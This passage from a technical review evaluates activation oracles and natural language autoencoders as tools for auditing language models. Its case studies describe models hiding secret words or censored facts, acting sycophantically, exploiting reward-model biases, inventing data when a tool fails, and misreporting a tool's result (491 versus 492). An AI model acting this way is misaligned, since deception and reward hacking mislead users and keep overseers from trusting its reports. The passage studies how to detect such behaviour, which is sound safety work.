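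They then trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to turn activations back into text, and gave the recovered text to an ordinary Llama. The Llama's average over the six kinds of fact was again 64%, so recovering the text is enough to get these scores. This doesn't prove that the verbalizer works this way, but it means the test can't show that the verbalizer does anything more.

This difficulty affects every method that reads activations. It is a particular concern for oracles because most of their training examples require recovering nearby text.

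### Answering without the activation

An oracle can also ignore the activation and answer from what it knows as a language model. Write q for the question, h for the activation and t(h) for the text that can be recovered from it. The two shortcuts are then

text inversion: P(answer | h, q) = P(answer | t(h), q)

own knowledge: P(answer | h, q) = P(answer | q)

Under text inversion, the oracle's answer stays the same when the model's internal state changes but the text does not. An oracle that uses only its own knowledge gives the same answers even with no activation.

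Jakkli and colleagues encountered the second shortcut when they asked about topics that Qwen3 censors. Qwen3's weights store facts about the Tiananmen Square protests, Falun Gong and the detention of Uyghurs that the model denies or refuses to discuss. The researchers asked the oracle whether the model was hiding information while it gave a censored reply. But the oracle is a fine-tuned copy of Qwen3, so its weights store the same facts.

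With three questions on each topic, the oracle detected censorship in five of nine trials with activations and seven of nine without them. A normal copy of Qwen that read the transcript also detected it in five. Nine trials are too few to show that activations made the oracle worse, but there is no sign that it needed them. The researchers suspect that training on questions about hidden information had partly undone Qwen's reluctance to discuss these subjects. If so, the oracle's willingness to discuss them could easily be mistaken for an ability to detect what the model was hiding.

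Li and colleagues found a related problem when the verbalizer contained information that the target model lacked. The verbalizer then fabricated answers from that information, as though the target contained it too.

### Tests that nearby text cannot solve

Jakkli and colleagues designed three tasks on Qwen3-32B in which the words near the activation don't give away the answer. The public oracle scored at or near chance on all three.

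In the arithmetic task, Qwen had to answer without written reasoning, and the oracle had to name the number Qwen was about to produce. The oracle gave "10" or "12" for almost every problem, including those with answers as different as 138 and −8369. For the longer expressions, Qwen may not have worked out the right answer at that point, so the activation may not have contained it. That doesn't explain why the oracle also failed on 1 + 1. The researchers note that the right number might have ranked high among the oracle's less likely answers, but they didn't check this.

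The missing-information task comes closest to changing the internal state while keeping the text fixed. Qwen received either a complete problem, such as one giving a swimming pool's length and width, or a version missing a necessary fact. The researchers took neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", from the reasoning on complete problems and inserted them into the reasoning on incomplete ones. The oracle therefore read activations at the same words whether or not Qwen had the information it needed.

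| Problem | Words at the activations | Oracle reports missing information |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Qwen's own | 59% |
| Incomplete | Qwen's own | 78% |
| Incomplete | Copied from the complete case | 57% |

The first two rows suggest a weak signal. If complete and incomplete problems are equally common, a report of missing information raises the probability that something is missing from 50% to 0.78 / (0.78 + 0.59) = 57%. But the signal disappeared when the problems in each pair had matching words, and the oracle gave both problems the same verdict in 53 of 54 pairs. It seems to have responded to the words rather than to Qwen's state. In the detailed results, the oracle never identified the missing fact, though the study's summary lists one case where it did. However, no probe showed that these activations contain information about the gap, so part of the failure could be due to the choice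 of layer or token.

The third task was to detect sycophancy, here meaning that a user's stated preference had changed Qwen's answer to a moral dilemma. Qwen's written reasoning supported the new answer without mentioning the user. The researchers measured AUC, the probability that the oracle gives a randomly chosen sycophantic response a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is chance. The oracle reached 0.60 when it received the whole response (the figure in the summary is about 0.55). A probe reached 0.77, but it was tested on its own training data, which inflates the figure. The test used ten prompts with a stated preference and ten without. If there was one response to each, the AUC would vary by about 0.13 through chance alone, so an oracle that was only guessing could easily reach 0.60.

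Bauer and colleagues dispute this result. They found that oracles for Qwen tend to answer "No" to everything, which hides what they have detected. Suppose an oracle gives "Yes" a probability of 30% for every sycophantic response and 10% for every honest one. It writes "No" each time and is right half the time, yet the probabilities separate the two groups perfectly. On Bauer and colleagues' own sycophancy test, the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50 but an AUC of 0.83.

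This is good evidence that some oracles detect more than their written answers show. It is less clear whether this explains the earlier failure, because Jakkli and colleagues also reported an AUC. The tendency to answer "No" would pull that figure towards 0.5 only if they calculated it from the written answers rather than from the probabilities. The two groups also used different tests. Even a high score wouldn't rule out text inversion, because the user's preference is in the prompt and the oracle might recover it from there.

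### Explaining why a model changes course

Reasoning models often stop and reconsider, typically with the word "Wait". Jakkli and colleagues collected about 2,300 of these cases where the preceding text didn't make the reason obvious, and asked the oracle what the model was uncertain about. About 10% of the answers were specific and correct. About 5% remained after they removed answers a language model could have guessed from the preceding text.

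They next took cases that the oracle had got right and edited the earlier reasoning so that the model reconsidered at the same words but for a different reason. In one original case, Qwen checked 17 × 23 = 391 with an algebraic identity, and the oracle's answer mentioned algebraic identities. In the edited version, Qwen checked only the last digit, and the oracle answered that the model was unsure of the result beyond the last digit. The oracle may have taken this from the words "units digit", which came just before the activations. Of 15 edited cases, the oracle updated correctly in eight, and all eight answers repeated a keyword from the nearby text. It gave the old answer in five and a new wrong one in two.

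The oracle may have had too little input. On a similar task, Bauer and colleagues gave the original oracle the last 50 activations instead of one, and its score rose above that of Qwen3-8B answering from the full text. The oracle could not gain that lead just by recovering the text perfectly and reasoning like an ordinary Qwen, but its extra training in answering questions might explain it.

Bauer and colleagues also mention an early run in which they trained a model on the same tasks with text in place of activations. This model performed about as well as the oracle, but they are too unsure of the run to treat it as strong evidence. If the result is correct, oracles could still show what a particular activation contains, but they would have no advantage for monitoring a model whose text is available.

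### Why secret words are easier to find

The original paper's results look surprisingly good given these failures. Karvonen and colleagues' oracles found secret words more often than earlier tools did, and they identified the gender that a model had learned to assume for its user in 97% of cases. In another test, a model received an instruction encoded in base64 and followed it without revealing it. The oracle reported the hidden instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier tool that reads internal states.

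The secret-word result is hard to explain by either shortcut. The word is nowhere in the text, and an oracle without activations would receive the same input for all 20 models, so it could be right for at most one of them. All four oracles tested by Torrielli and colleagues scored well above that 5% limit. The encoded instruction is weaker evidence, because the code is in the prompt and a reader that recovered the code could decode it.

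A test called PersonaQA also rules out simple text inversion. Researchers fine-tune a model on facts about 100 invented people, such as a favourite food, then show it only a name. Li and colleagues, who devised the test, found no significant advantage over chance for verbalizers trained on LatentQA alone. With the full training mix, the oracles for open models named the right fact about 14% of the time, a real but small gain over the 5% for an untrained copy. The facts may have been hard to read from the activations, since the fine-tuned models themselves did little better than chance when asked the same questions in yes-or-no form.

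To explain the contrast with their own tasks, Jakkli and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning a model on one narrow secret may push all its activations in a consistent direction, much as steering does. Oracles are good at detecting steering. When they added a weak "pirate" vector to Qwen, its reply about its day hardly changed, and a language model reading the reply detected nothing unusual. But the oracle's answers mentioned the sea and a mischievous mood.

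A constant shift in one direction is much easier to detect than a brief thought about a missing fact. Karvonen and colleagues had tried to avoid such obvious traces by mixing the secret-word training with 90% ordinary chat, but that may not remove them. If the explanation is right, an oracle's success with planted secrets is weak evidence that it can follow a model's reasoning from one sentence to the next.

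### The wording of the question

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the LatentQA data to train NLA verbalizers for Opus 4.6 to answer questions. Simple rewordings raised or lowered the scores by about 10%. For example, one question was worded both as "Why did the assistant answer with this?" and as "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?" The second version supplies a possible explanation, so the verbalizer only has to answer yes.

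An effect of this size matters when comparing methods, since the oracle's lead on the encoded instructions was seven points. Karvonen and colleagues wrote two questions for each task and used whichever did better on separate validation prompts. That is a fair way to choose a question, but an investigator with a new model and no known answers can't do it.

Donnelly and colleagues controlled for one effect of wording when they asked whether a model believed it was in evaluation or in deployment. Because an oracle may favour the option it read last, they asked the question in both orders and averaged the scores. If s is the real preference for "evaluation" and b is the advantage of coming last, the average is

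½[(s + b) + (s − b)] = s

The order effect cancels, but any effect of mentioning evaluation at all remains.

The oracles trained from Opus 4.6 also hallucinated confidently. Asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, one oracle said that users had chosen the name "C4YOURSELF" to be "sticky" in people's minds, though the request had nothing to do with memorable brand names. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found inventions like this harder to interpret than an NLA's, because the oracle can build a story around the question. They caution that their simple recipe, which used one narrow set of questions, probably made both faults worse.

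The opposite fault is ignoring the question. For comparison, the same researchers first trained some copies of Opus 4.6 to reproduce up to 50 tokens preceding an activation, then gave them the question-answering training. These copies often did as well as those that had begun as NLAs. But on a test about the model's chain of thought, the copies trained on two or three million nearby-text examples ignored the question and tried to reproduce the preceding words. This is a clear case of text inversion and is easy to spot. The question-answering training had not overridden the earlier training.

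### Asking or reading an open description

An NLA is not given a question that could suggest an answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give its claims more weight. For the English prompt that Opus 4.6 answered in Russian, an oracle asked whether the model thought the user was Russian could have guessed "yes" from the question alone. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian without that cue. In five transcripts with different language switches, its descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language the model was about to use and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages.

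The formula for odds shows what each approach is good for. Suppose, with invented rates, that an oracle says "yes" in 80% of cases where the claim is true and 40% where it is false. An NLA mentions the same claim in 30% of true cases and 1% of false ones. Starting from a probability of 50%, the results are:

| Outcome | Ratio | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle says "yes" | 2 | 67% |
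| Oracle says "no" | 0.33 | 25% |
| NLA mentions it | 30 | 97% |
| NLA doesn't mention it | 0.71 | 41% |

At these rates, an unprompted mention is much stronger evidence than a "yes", but the lack of a mention is weak evidence. It was misleading in one real case, a safety test in which Opus 4.6 could blackmail an engineer. The model sometimes wrote that it suspected a test, but the NLA's descriptions mentioned this suspicion less often than the written responses did. This is partly because the researchers read only 50 tokens of each long response, but even descriptions of tokens right next to the written suspicion didn't mention it.

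A specific question makes the oracle address a topic, but the investigator must already suspect something to ask it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues doubt that anyone would have thought to ask the question that led to the faulty Russian training data. Oracles can also take open questions. To find out what fine-tuning had changed, Karvonen and colleagues gave their oracle the difference between two models' activations and asked, "Can you describe what is happening in this text?" This question doesn't hint at risky financial advice, so an answer that points to finance is better evidence than a "yes" to a question that mentioned it.

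## How practitioners test a verbalizer and check a description

The odds formula in the previous section uses two rates: how often a verbalizer makes a claim when the claim is true, and how often it does so when the claim is false. Researchers can estimate these rates only by testing the verbalizer on cases where they know the truth. The rates also differ between kinds of claim, so a single puzzling description needs further checks.

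### Shuffled pairs and random vectors

A verbalizer that ignored its input could still write plausible text, so the first thing to test is whether its descriptions depend on the activations. The baseline comes from pairing descriptions with the wrong activations, and Dingeto calls the average cosine similarity of these mismatched pairs the floor.

A score above the floor shows that the description contains something specific to its activation, but that may be only the topic or the last word. The NLA that Denamganaï tested distinguished the true description from descriptions of other conversations in every comparison, but did little better than chance when the alternative was a copy of the true description with one false claim. Denamganaï therefore recommends testing NLAs against false descriptions that are as specific as the true one.

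Shuffling can also show whether descriptions predict anything about the model's behaviour. In *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, Sood asked two models survey questions, once plainly and once with pressure towards one of the options. A trial counted as swayed if the model's answer changed to that option. Sood then had an NLA describe the activation at the end of the pressured prompt, and tested whether a simple word-counting classifier could tell swayed from unswayed trials using the descriptions.

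When Sood paired the descriptions with outcomes from other trials, the classifier's AUC was about 0.5, as expected by chance. With the correct outcomes, it reached 0.601 for one kind of pressure, which looks like a weak but real signal. The model's answer alone also predicts whether it was swayed, so Sood ran the classifier on the answers alone as well.

| Pressure | Descriptions | Answer alone | Linear probe on the activation |
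|---|---|---|---|
| A person states a preference | 0.601 | 0.616 | 0.683 |
| "Most people" chose an option | 0.577 | 0.579 | 0.859 |

The descriptions predicted the model's answer almost perfectly, but gave the classifier no more information about whether the pressure had changed that answer. The probe shows that the activation contained this information, at least for the second kind of pressure. However, the probe had the advantage of being trained on this exact question, and a classifier that counts words may miss something a careful reader would notice.

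Steering experiments use random vectors as a control because any large enough disturbance can change what a model writes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore compared the "penalty" vector with random ones in the odd-number experiment. A researcher could also give random vectors to the verbalizer and count how often a suspicious claim appears in the descriptions. But random vectors are unlike real activations, so activations from comparable, innocent transcripts are a better control for checking descriptions. Blasi Núñez and colleagues needed such a control to discover that "book" appeared in descriptions of models hiding different words.

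### Tasks with known answers

After researchers establish that the descriptions depend on the activations, they can test whether a description contains a particular fact. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with five tasks designed so that they knew the right answer. In one, the target model reads about 30 multiple-choice questions, each with a black square beside one option. The square marks either the correct option in every question or an incorrect option in every question, and a grader has to determine which from the NLA's description.

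These tasks can reveal when a verbalizer's descriptions are fluent but uninformative, and the researchers use them mainly to compare stages of the same training run. The rise from 83% to 86% on the classification task is hard to interpret. The researchers suggest that the activation may lack the remaining information, that the test may be noisy, or that even a perfect verbalizer would struggle to put the information into words. They also acknowledge that a language model given the full text would probably do well on all five tasks, so a high score doesn't show that anyone needs an NLA to get the answer.

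Secret words are a harder test because they never appear in the text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) took NLAs for four models and applied them, unchanged, to versions of those models fine-tuned to hide the word "moon", "ship" or "snow". The descriptions contained the secret word at 14–27% of positions. This result would be easier to interpret alongside a baseline, for example how often the same NLAs write "moon" for models with other secret words.

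AObench, by Bauer and colleagues, is the broadest set of tests for activation oracles, with eleven evaluations. In some, the oracle has to state a fact, such as a secret word, a number in a sum, or the answer the model would give if someone interrupted its reasoning. In others, the oracle has to judge whether the model is about to backtrack, lacks a necessary fact, or is being sycophantic.

One test takes activations from identical tokens that follow different earlier text and checks whether the oracle's answers differ meaningfully. An oracle that only recovers the words at those positions would fail. The test rules out only this crudest form of text inversion, because an oracle could still pass by recovering the earlier text from the activations.

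AObench scores vagueness and hallucination separately, because an oracle can improve on one while getting worse on the other. Bauer and colleagues report that hallucination rose at first when they trained their oracle to be more specific, since specific claims are easier to prove wrong.

The overall score is adjusted so that guessing earns zero. The original oracle scores 0.244 and their best version scores 0.435. They used the same tests while developing that version, so its lead could be smaller on other people's tests. They warn that the model judges are noisy on open-ended answers, and recommend having a person read each new oracle's answers as well.

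### Comparison with a reader of the text

Denamganaï points out that a tool that reads activations can outperform a reader of the transcript only on questions the transcript doesn't settle. The input-only baseline from Li and colleagues, in which an ordinary copy of the model reads the text, shows whether a test contains such questions. Their test on currencies and athletes contained none.

Li and colleagues designed their PersonaQA test, which uses invented people, to avoid this problem. It has three versions. In the first, each person's home country, favourite food and other attributes match the stereotypes associated with their name. The second shuffles the attributes among the people, and the third invents both the names and the attributes. They fine-tuned a Llama model on each version and asked a LatentQA-trained verbalizer about its activations. The verbalizer named the right country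 72% of the time in the first version, 3% in the second and never in the third. The Llama model had learned new facts each time, so the verbalizer's success on the first version seems to have come from stereotypes about names.

To see whether the verbalizer had only lacked the vocabulary for the invented facts, researchers trained it on those facts. Its accuracy then averaged about 24% over the six attributes. But it averaged about 27% when given activations from a target Llama model that had never learned the facts. A verbalizer that reported only what was in the activations would have scored zero on that model. A test of a verbalizer should therefore include a target model that lacks the knowledge being tested.

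The latent-knowledge tests in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* look for facts that the target model recognises but can't or won't report when asked. There are three:

- the age group of a blog's author (901 posts)
- the period in which a book was written, between 1700 and 1920 (996 excerpts)
- the native language of someone writing an English essay, out of nine (849 essays)

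The researchers removed documents that stated or directly implied the answer. They then asked Qwen3-8B for each attribute in 32 different wordings, once with the document and once with NLA descriptions of four to eight activations from it. With almost every wording, Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions than with the document.

This is better evidence than a high score on the currency questions, because the same reader did better with the descriptions than with the text. The activations may contain clues that Qwen doesn't use when answering as an assistant. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so the clues are in the text, and a stronger reader could find them without an NLA. The verbalizer is a fine-tuned copy of Qwen, and its training may also have made it more likely to guess at an author's background. It would be fairer to compare it with a copy of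 Qwen trained to write similar descriptions from the text.

The same paper includes a test closer to a safety audit. The researchers gave Qwen clerical tasks that were impossible because a tool was broken, and kept the tasks in which it reliably invented the missing information without admitting it. A judge then looked for signs in the NLA's descriptions that Qwen represented the information as false, such as the phrase "mock license records". The judge raised a false alarm only about 1% of the time on transcripts without invented information. But the results varied so much between training runs that the researchers didn't use the test to compare NLAs. A reader of the transcript might also notice the broken tool.

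Results have been worse in tests of predicting what the model would have done in other circumstances. The paper cites a study by Adam Karvonen and colleagues in which NLAs and several other tools were no more useful than reading the transcript for predicting whether editing the prompt would change a model's behaviour. Sood's survey questions gave similar results.

### An audit from start to finish

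In the tests described so far, a grader knows what question to ask. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether an investigator that did not know what to ask could use an NLA to find the cause of a model's strange behaviour. The investigator was an AI agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the model was the variant of Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit the biases of reward models. The agent could talk to the model and, depending on the run, use an NLA, a sparse autoencoder or a search of the training data. It succeeded if its report established that the model knew its habits exploited documented flaws in reward models.

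Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, agents with an NLA won 12–15% of the time, while agents without one won less than 3% of the time, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then read in the NLA descriptions that this was a known reward-model bias.

The win rate depends on an agent's search strategy as well as its tools. When agents could search all the training data, an NLA still raised their win rate. When they could search only the pretraining text, search alone worked well and the NLA added nothing. Agents limited to the pretraining text also did better than agents with access to all the data. The documents about the fictional Oxford study were in the pretraining text, but agents tended to assume that bad behaviour comes from later training, so they searched there when they could.

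The NLA helped agents connect the model's habits to one cause, but it didn't significantly increase the number of habits they found. Its success rate is also low for practical use. If runs were independent, five runs would produce at least one success about half the time, but someone investigating an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which report to believe.

Several choices favoured the NLA. It read the layer where earlier researchers had located the concept. The researchers also found that their grading rules undervalued evidence from the model's internals, so they changed the rules to give it more credit. They adjusted the grader until it agreed with their own grades on 22 reports, so this agreement isn't independent evidence of the grader's accuracy.

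The NLA also started as a copy of the altered Haiku. Its training text didn't mention the Oxford study, but the altered Haiku had already learned about it. The verbalizer could therefore have contributed the idea, as in Li and colleagues' experiment with invented people. An auditor might not mind, since the clue would still come from a copy of the suspect model, but it would then be wrong to conclude that the activation contained the idea. Running the same NLA on activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 would help to show whether the idea came from the verbalizer or the activation.

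### When FVE scores can be compared

FVE is the only number that nearly every NLA project reports, but ranking projects by it can be misleading because the choice of baseline alone can change the score, as with the ten-point difference that ceselder warns about.

FVE also depends on the test texts. A mean squared error of 0.18 on varied texts, whose activations have a variance of 0.60, gives an FVE of 1 − 0.18/0.60 = 0.70. On a set of similar prompts with a variance of 0.25, the same error gives an FVE of 1 − 0.18/0.25 = 0.28. Blasi Núñez and colleagues calculated their scores for neutral prompts on short sentences they had written themselves, such as "The train departs from platform four at nine o'clock." There is no reason to expect these scores to match those on web pages or long chats.

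On a narrow enough set of inputs, an NLA's reconstructions can be less accurate than a constant prediction. Researchers tested the released Qwen2.5-7B NLA on activations from competition maths problems. Its reconstructions were usually further from the original activations than the average activation for those problems was. After the researchers corrected a bias shared by all the reconstructions, most were closer than the average. The NLA had therefore captured some differences between the problems, although its uncorrected score did not reflect this.

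Small test sets add noise, so a gap of a few points from ceselder's Gemma-4 score, which comes from only 20 prompts, means little.

Knowing what score a trivial method would get also helps. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, a reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens of the source text, with no description, reached an FVE of 0.64. An NLA that read 12 consecutive activations reached about 0.8, but its descriptions copied an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text, so much of its score could come from copying. A fair comparison between two NLAs for the same model would use the same activations, layer and baseline, and include a text-only score.

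### Testing the judge

Most of these tests depend on a language model to read the descriptions, and it can make mistakes. Sood tested a judge by showing it 40 pairs of descriptions, one from a swayed trial and one from an unswayed trial, and asking which was which. Sood then planted a word in every swayed description. The word occurred nowhere else, so a judge that detected it could have got every pair right. This one scored 43.0% on the Qwen model's descriptions and 70.5% on the Gemma model's. Guessing would score 50%. Sood stopped using the judge for the other experiments.

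The planted word was unrelated to influence, so a judge reading for meaning had some reason to ignore it. Even so, the result shows that a judge's failure to find a signal is weak evidence that the signal is missing.

Comparing the judge with people is a more direct check. Two of Fraser-Taliente's colleagues did this for the judge that looks for signs that a model suspects it is being tested. They graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the judge on 97%. The significance of that figure depends on the share of positive cases. If only 5% of the descriptions had mentioned a test, a judge that always answered "no" would have agreed with the human graders 95% of the time. Reporting errors separately for positive and negative cases avoids this problem.

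### The source text and neighbouring tokens

A verbalizer that passes these tests can still describe a particular transcript incorrectly. The quickest check is to reread the source text. This reveals invented details like the white jacket, but it can't confirm or rule out claims about the model's internal reasoning.

Anthropic recommends reading descriptions for themes instead of single claims. But knowing that an activation concerns "instructions" doesn't help much in determining whether the model is following a particular hidden instruction.

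A specific claim can be more credible when it recurs in descriptions of nearby tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on the last ten tokens of each text, then counted how many of the earlier descriptions contained each claim from the final one. They found that recurring claims were more likely to be true.

The size of this effect matters. About 28% of claims about named entities are true. Suppose, as an invented illustration, that 60% of true claims and 30% of false claims recur at nearby tokens. The probability that a recurring claim is true is then

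(0.28 × 0.60) / (0.28 × 0.60 + 0.72 × 0.30) = 0.168 / 0.384 ≈ 44%

Recurrence raises the probability that a claim is true from 28% to 44%, so the claim is still more likely to be false than true. If the claim doesn't recur, the probability falls to about 18%. With the same recurrence rates, the probability for a recurring theme would rise from 64% to about 78%.

When a claim appears at ten tokens, the ten descriptions aren't independent evidence for it, because the activations come from nearly the same text and the same verbalizer describes them all. For example, a verbalizer that tends to add the Joseon chronicle to any passage on Korean history can add it at each token. Requiring a claim to recur can also rule out correct descriptions of thoughts that the model represents only briefly. The check takes a fair amount of compute too, because an NLA generates about 500 tokens for each activation.

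Another kind of repetition is to sample several answers about the same activations. Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle for the secret word ten times and kept the answer only if at least eight samples agreed. Accuracy among the kept answers was 94.3%, up from 46.6% without the filter, but only 19.4% of cases passed. About 18% of all cases therefore ended with a correct answer, which means the filter discarded most of the correct answers along with the wrong ones. Agreement is also easier to define for a single word than for a description of a plan. And agreement doesn't show that an answer is correct, since an oracle that answers "10" to every sum is also consistent.

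### Deleting or adding a claim

A researcher who has the reconstructor can also delete a claim from the description and see whether the reconstruction gets worse, though Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that this is only a weak check on any one claim.

A claim can be true even if deleting it barely changes the reconstruction. The description of the carrot couplet mentions a rabbit in almost every paragraph, so deleting one mention leaves the reconstructor with several others. Deleting every mention of an idea at once avoids this problem. A large effect doesn't show that a claim is true either, as with the market and the mirror in Dingeto's story about Mia.

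Sood added claims instead of deleting them. Each of 200 descriptions received a true sentence about whether the user's opinion had moved the model, a false one, or an unrelated one of similar length. The true sentence helped the reconstruction no more than the false one, so an auditor couldn't have used the reconstructor to tell which was true. Both made the reconstruction worse than the unrelated sentence did. Sood suggests that training never rewarded the verbalizer for reporting this kind of influence. The reconstructor may also handle these sentences badly because they are unlike the descriptions it trained on.

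### Evidence from outside the verbalizer

The repetition and reconstruction checks rely on the same models whose reliability is in question. Sparse autoencoders provide a more independent check because they are trained without written descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the features active in an activation generally agree well with the NLA's description of it, but they say this agreement is hard to measure because descriptions are usually more specific than features. For example, a feature for Korean history would support the theme of the Joseon passage but not the name of the chronicle.

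The lack of a matching feature in a sparse autoencoder is weak evidence against a claim. In the audit of the altered Haiku, the autoencoder had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for reward-model bias, the relevant concept.

Practitioners can test a description by changing the prompt, which requires no access to the model's internals. The English prompt that Opus 4.6 answered in Russian contained the word "vodka", an obvious possible cause. But the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian before that word appeared, which suggested another cause. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", Opus still answered in Russian.

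Steering tests whether the described content affects behaviour, but the result can depend on the choice of control. Researchers asked Gemma-3-27B for the smallest positive n for which 2ⁿ + 1 and 2ⁿ − 1 are both composite. The answer is 6, but Gemma gave 561. The NLA's description mentioned Carmichael numbers, a class of composite numbers whose smallest member is 561. When the researchers removed this mention and steered with the difference between the original and edited descriptions, Gemma answered 6.

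On 65 problems that seemed suitable for steering, the vector made for a problem corrected Gemma's answer in 11 cases, and a vector made for a different problem did so in 10. A correction therefore doesn't prove that the NLA had found the mistake, because a disturbance of roughly the right kind was often enough. This makes steering with vectors from unrelated edits a stricter control than random noise.

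Searching the training data can show where a behaviour came from, as it did for the Russian replies. Only someone with access to the data can do this, and it works best with a specific clue about what to look for. Finding matching examples makes an explanation much more plausible, but only retraining the model without them would show that they caused the behaviour.

### A full check: the rigged tool

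The case of the rigged code tool, from the pre-release audit of Opus 4.6, combines several of these checks. Before the auditors used an NLA, automated tests had shown that Opus sometimes ignored a tool's output when the result was wrong or surprising. The auditors then studied the transcript in which Opus reported 491 although the tool had returned 492. The system prompt told Opus that the user couldn't see the tool's output, but also to report results accurately.

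One worry was that Opus had planned to deceive the user. The NLA's descriptions referred to the answer Opus had worked out in advance. They also referred to deception and to knowing that something was incorrect, but only at the token where Opus gave its answer. The auditors therefore concluded that Opus had noticed the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive.

A rule of trusting only repeated claims would have discarded the references to deception. The auditors instead used the position of those references as evidence. This is reasonable, but it relies on the absence of such references at the earlier tokens, and NLAs often leave things out.

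The attribution graph supported the claim about the stored answer, but not the claim that Opus noticed the discrepancy. Practitioners could test the second claim by running the same transcript with a tool that returns 491 and checking whether the references to deception disappear. The graph also only estimates causes from gradients, so they could test the stored answer directly by suppressing the "ends in 91" feature while Opus reads the question and checking whether it then reports 492.

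## Training changes meant to reduce invention

An auditor can run such checks on a few important claims but not on every description a verbalizer writes, so several groups have tried to train verbalizers that invent fewer details. Some changed the reward or the reconstruction task, others changed the verbalizer's input or its training questions, and one researcher changed the target model.

Most of these changes have side effects, such as repetitive or vague text. A more basic concern is that a verbalizer rewarded for agreeing with the source text may get better at guessing what texts usually contain without getting any better at reading activations. Few of the studies control for this.

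### Preference training on reconstructed text

In AVPO, by Zhao and colleagues, one model guesses the source text and another answers questions from the guess. The first model starts by learning to reproduce texts token by token. At this stage, a wrong comma counts as much as a wrong name, so this training doesn't teach the model which content matters.

Preference training is meant to teach that. The model writes eight reconstructions of each text, and each one earns the reward

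R = 0.35 G + 0.35 D + 0.30 A

G measures the gist. Qwen3-32B answers a question about the overall meaning from the reconstruction alone, then grades the answer against the source text on a scale that runs from 0 to 1. D does the same for a question about a detail. A compares the proper nouns and numbers in the two texts:

A = 2 × (items in both texts) / (items in source + items in reconstruction)

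This is an F1 score, so it falls when the reconstruction omits a name or adds a wrong one. In Zhao and colleagues' example, the source contains Alice, Paris and 2024, and the reconstruction contains Alice and London. One item matches, so A = 2 × 1 / (3 + 2) = 0.4. If the same reconstruction scored 0.75 for gist and 0.25 for detail, its reward would be 0.35 × 0.75 + 0.35 × 0.25 + 0.30 × 0.4 = 0.47.

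Leaving out London would raise A to 2 × 1 / (3 + 1) = 0.5, so the reward discourages wrong names, but only mildly. Suppose the model has written only Alice and could add a name that has probability p of being right. Adding it gives an expected score of 2(1 + p)/5, which is above 0.5 whenever p exceeds 25%. If the reconstruction has no correct name yet, A is already 0 and a guess can't lower it. The question-based rewards are no stricter, because answering that the text doesn't contain the information earns 0, the same as a wrong answer.

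Zhao and colleagues then pair the reconstruction with the highest reward, z⁺, with the one with the lowest, z⁻, and keep the pair if the rewards differ by more than 0.2. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model on these pairs by minimising

−log σ( β [ log π(z⁺|h)/π₀(z⁺|h) − log π(z⁻|h)/π₀(z⁻|h) ] )

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is a frozen copy from the start of the round, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred text becomes more probable relative to the rejected text. Each later round samples new reconstructions from the latest model.

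| Activations from | Text written by | Gist | Detail | Outputs with heavy repetition | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.415 → 0.593 | 0.500 → 0.624 | 0.6% → 28.4% | 27 → 49 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B | 0.346 → 0.625 | 0.433 → 0.623 | 1.5% → 36.6% | 29 → 48 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | Mistral-Small-24B | 0.438 → 0.572 | 0.508 → 0.602 | 0.3% → 55.5% | 26 → 47 |

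The table shows the scores before preference training and after four rounds. An output counts as heavily repetitive if at least half of its four-token sequences have already occurred in it. Zhao and colleagues never let such an output be the preferred one in a pair, but heavily repetitive outputs still became common. This is probably because the model answering the questions needs a fact to appear only once, so repetition usually has little effect on the score. But on Wikipedia passages, about 13% of Llama's outputs degenerated into repetition after preference training, and these accounted for about 70% of a drop in the detail score.

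Preference training (DPO) seems to help because it compares good texts with bad ones. In a test on Qwen3-4B, one round of DPO raised the gist score from 0.254 to 0.334, while ordinary fine-tuning on just the preferred texts raised it only to 0.257. DPO did much less for names and numbers. Their score went from 0.232 to 0.228 under the same reward, and reached only 0.242 even when it was the whole reward.

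Results for invented names were more encouraging in a test on 250 clinical summaries, a kind of text that was not in the training data. Each summary is one sentence with a patient's name, age, sex and complaint. Verbalizers trained to answer questions directly gave invented names for 87–99% of the patients, while AVPO did so for only 10%. AVPO usually left the name out, and it gave the right name for just 3% of the patients.

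The preference reward did not cause this, because the rate was already 6% before preference training. The low rate probably comes from writing out the text first. The answering model can detect that a reconstruction contains no name, whereas the other verbalizers were trained on questions that always had an answer. Preference training made some facts less accurate. The share of ages correct to within two years fell from 49% to 27%, and accuracy on the patient's sex fell from 96% to 70%, which the answering model also achieves with no text.

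### Checking an NLA's claims during training

A self-published experiment on Qwen3.6-27B added a simpler check to the NLA reward. A program extracts the names, numbers and similar specifics from a description and searches for them in the source text:

g = specifics found in the text / specifics in the description

If a description mentions Jake and 17 but only Jake occurs in the text, g is 0.5. The average g on unseen texts rose from 0.124 to 0.417 over 800 more training steps with g in the reward, while FVE barely changed, from 0.413 to 0.419. A panel of ten language-model judges preferred the new descriptions 84% of the time.

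FVE stayed stable after the change, even though the false specifics had mattered to the reconstructor. Before the change, about 90% of the specifics had no support in the text, yet swapping them for others of the same kind lowered FVE by 0.219. Rewriting topics and style lowered it by only 0.072. True names can apparently help the reconstructor as much as the false ones did.

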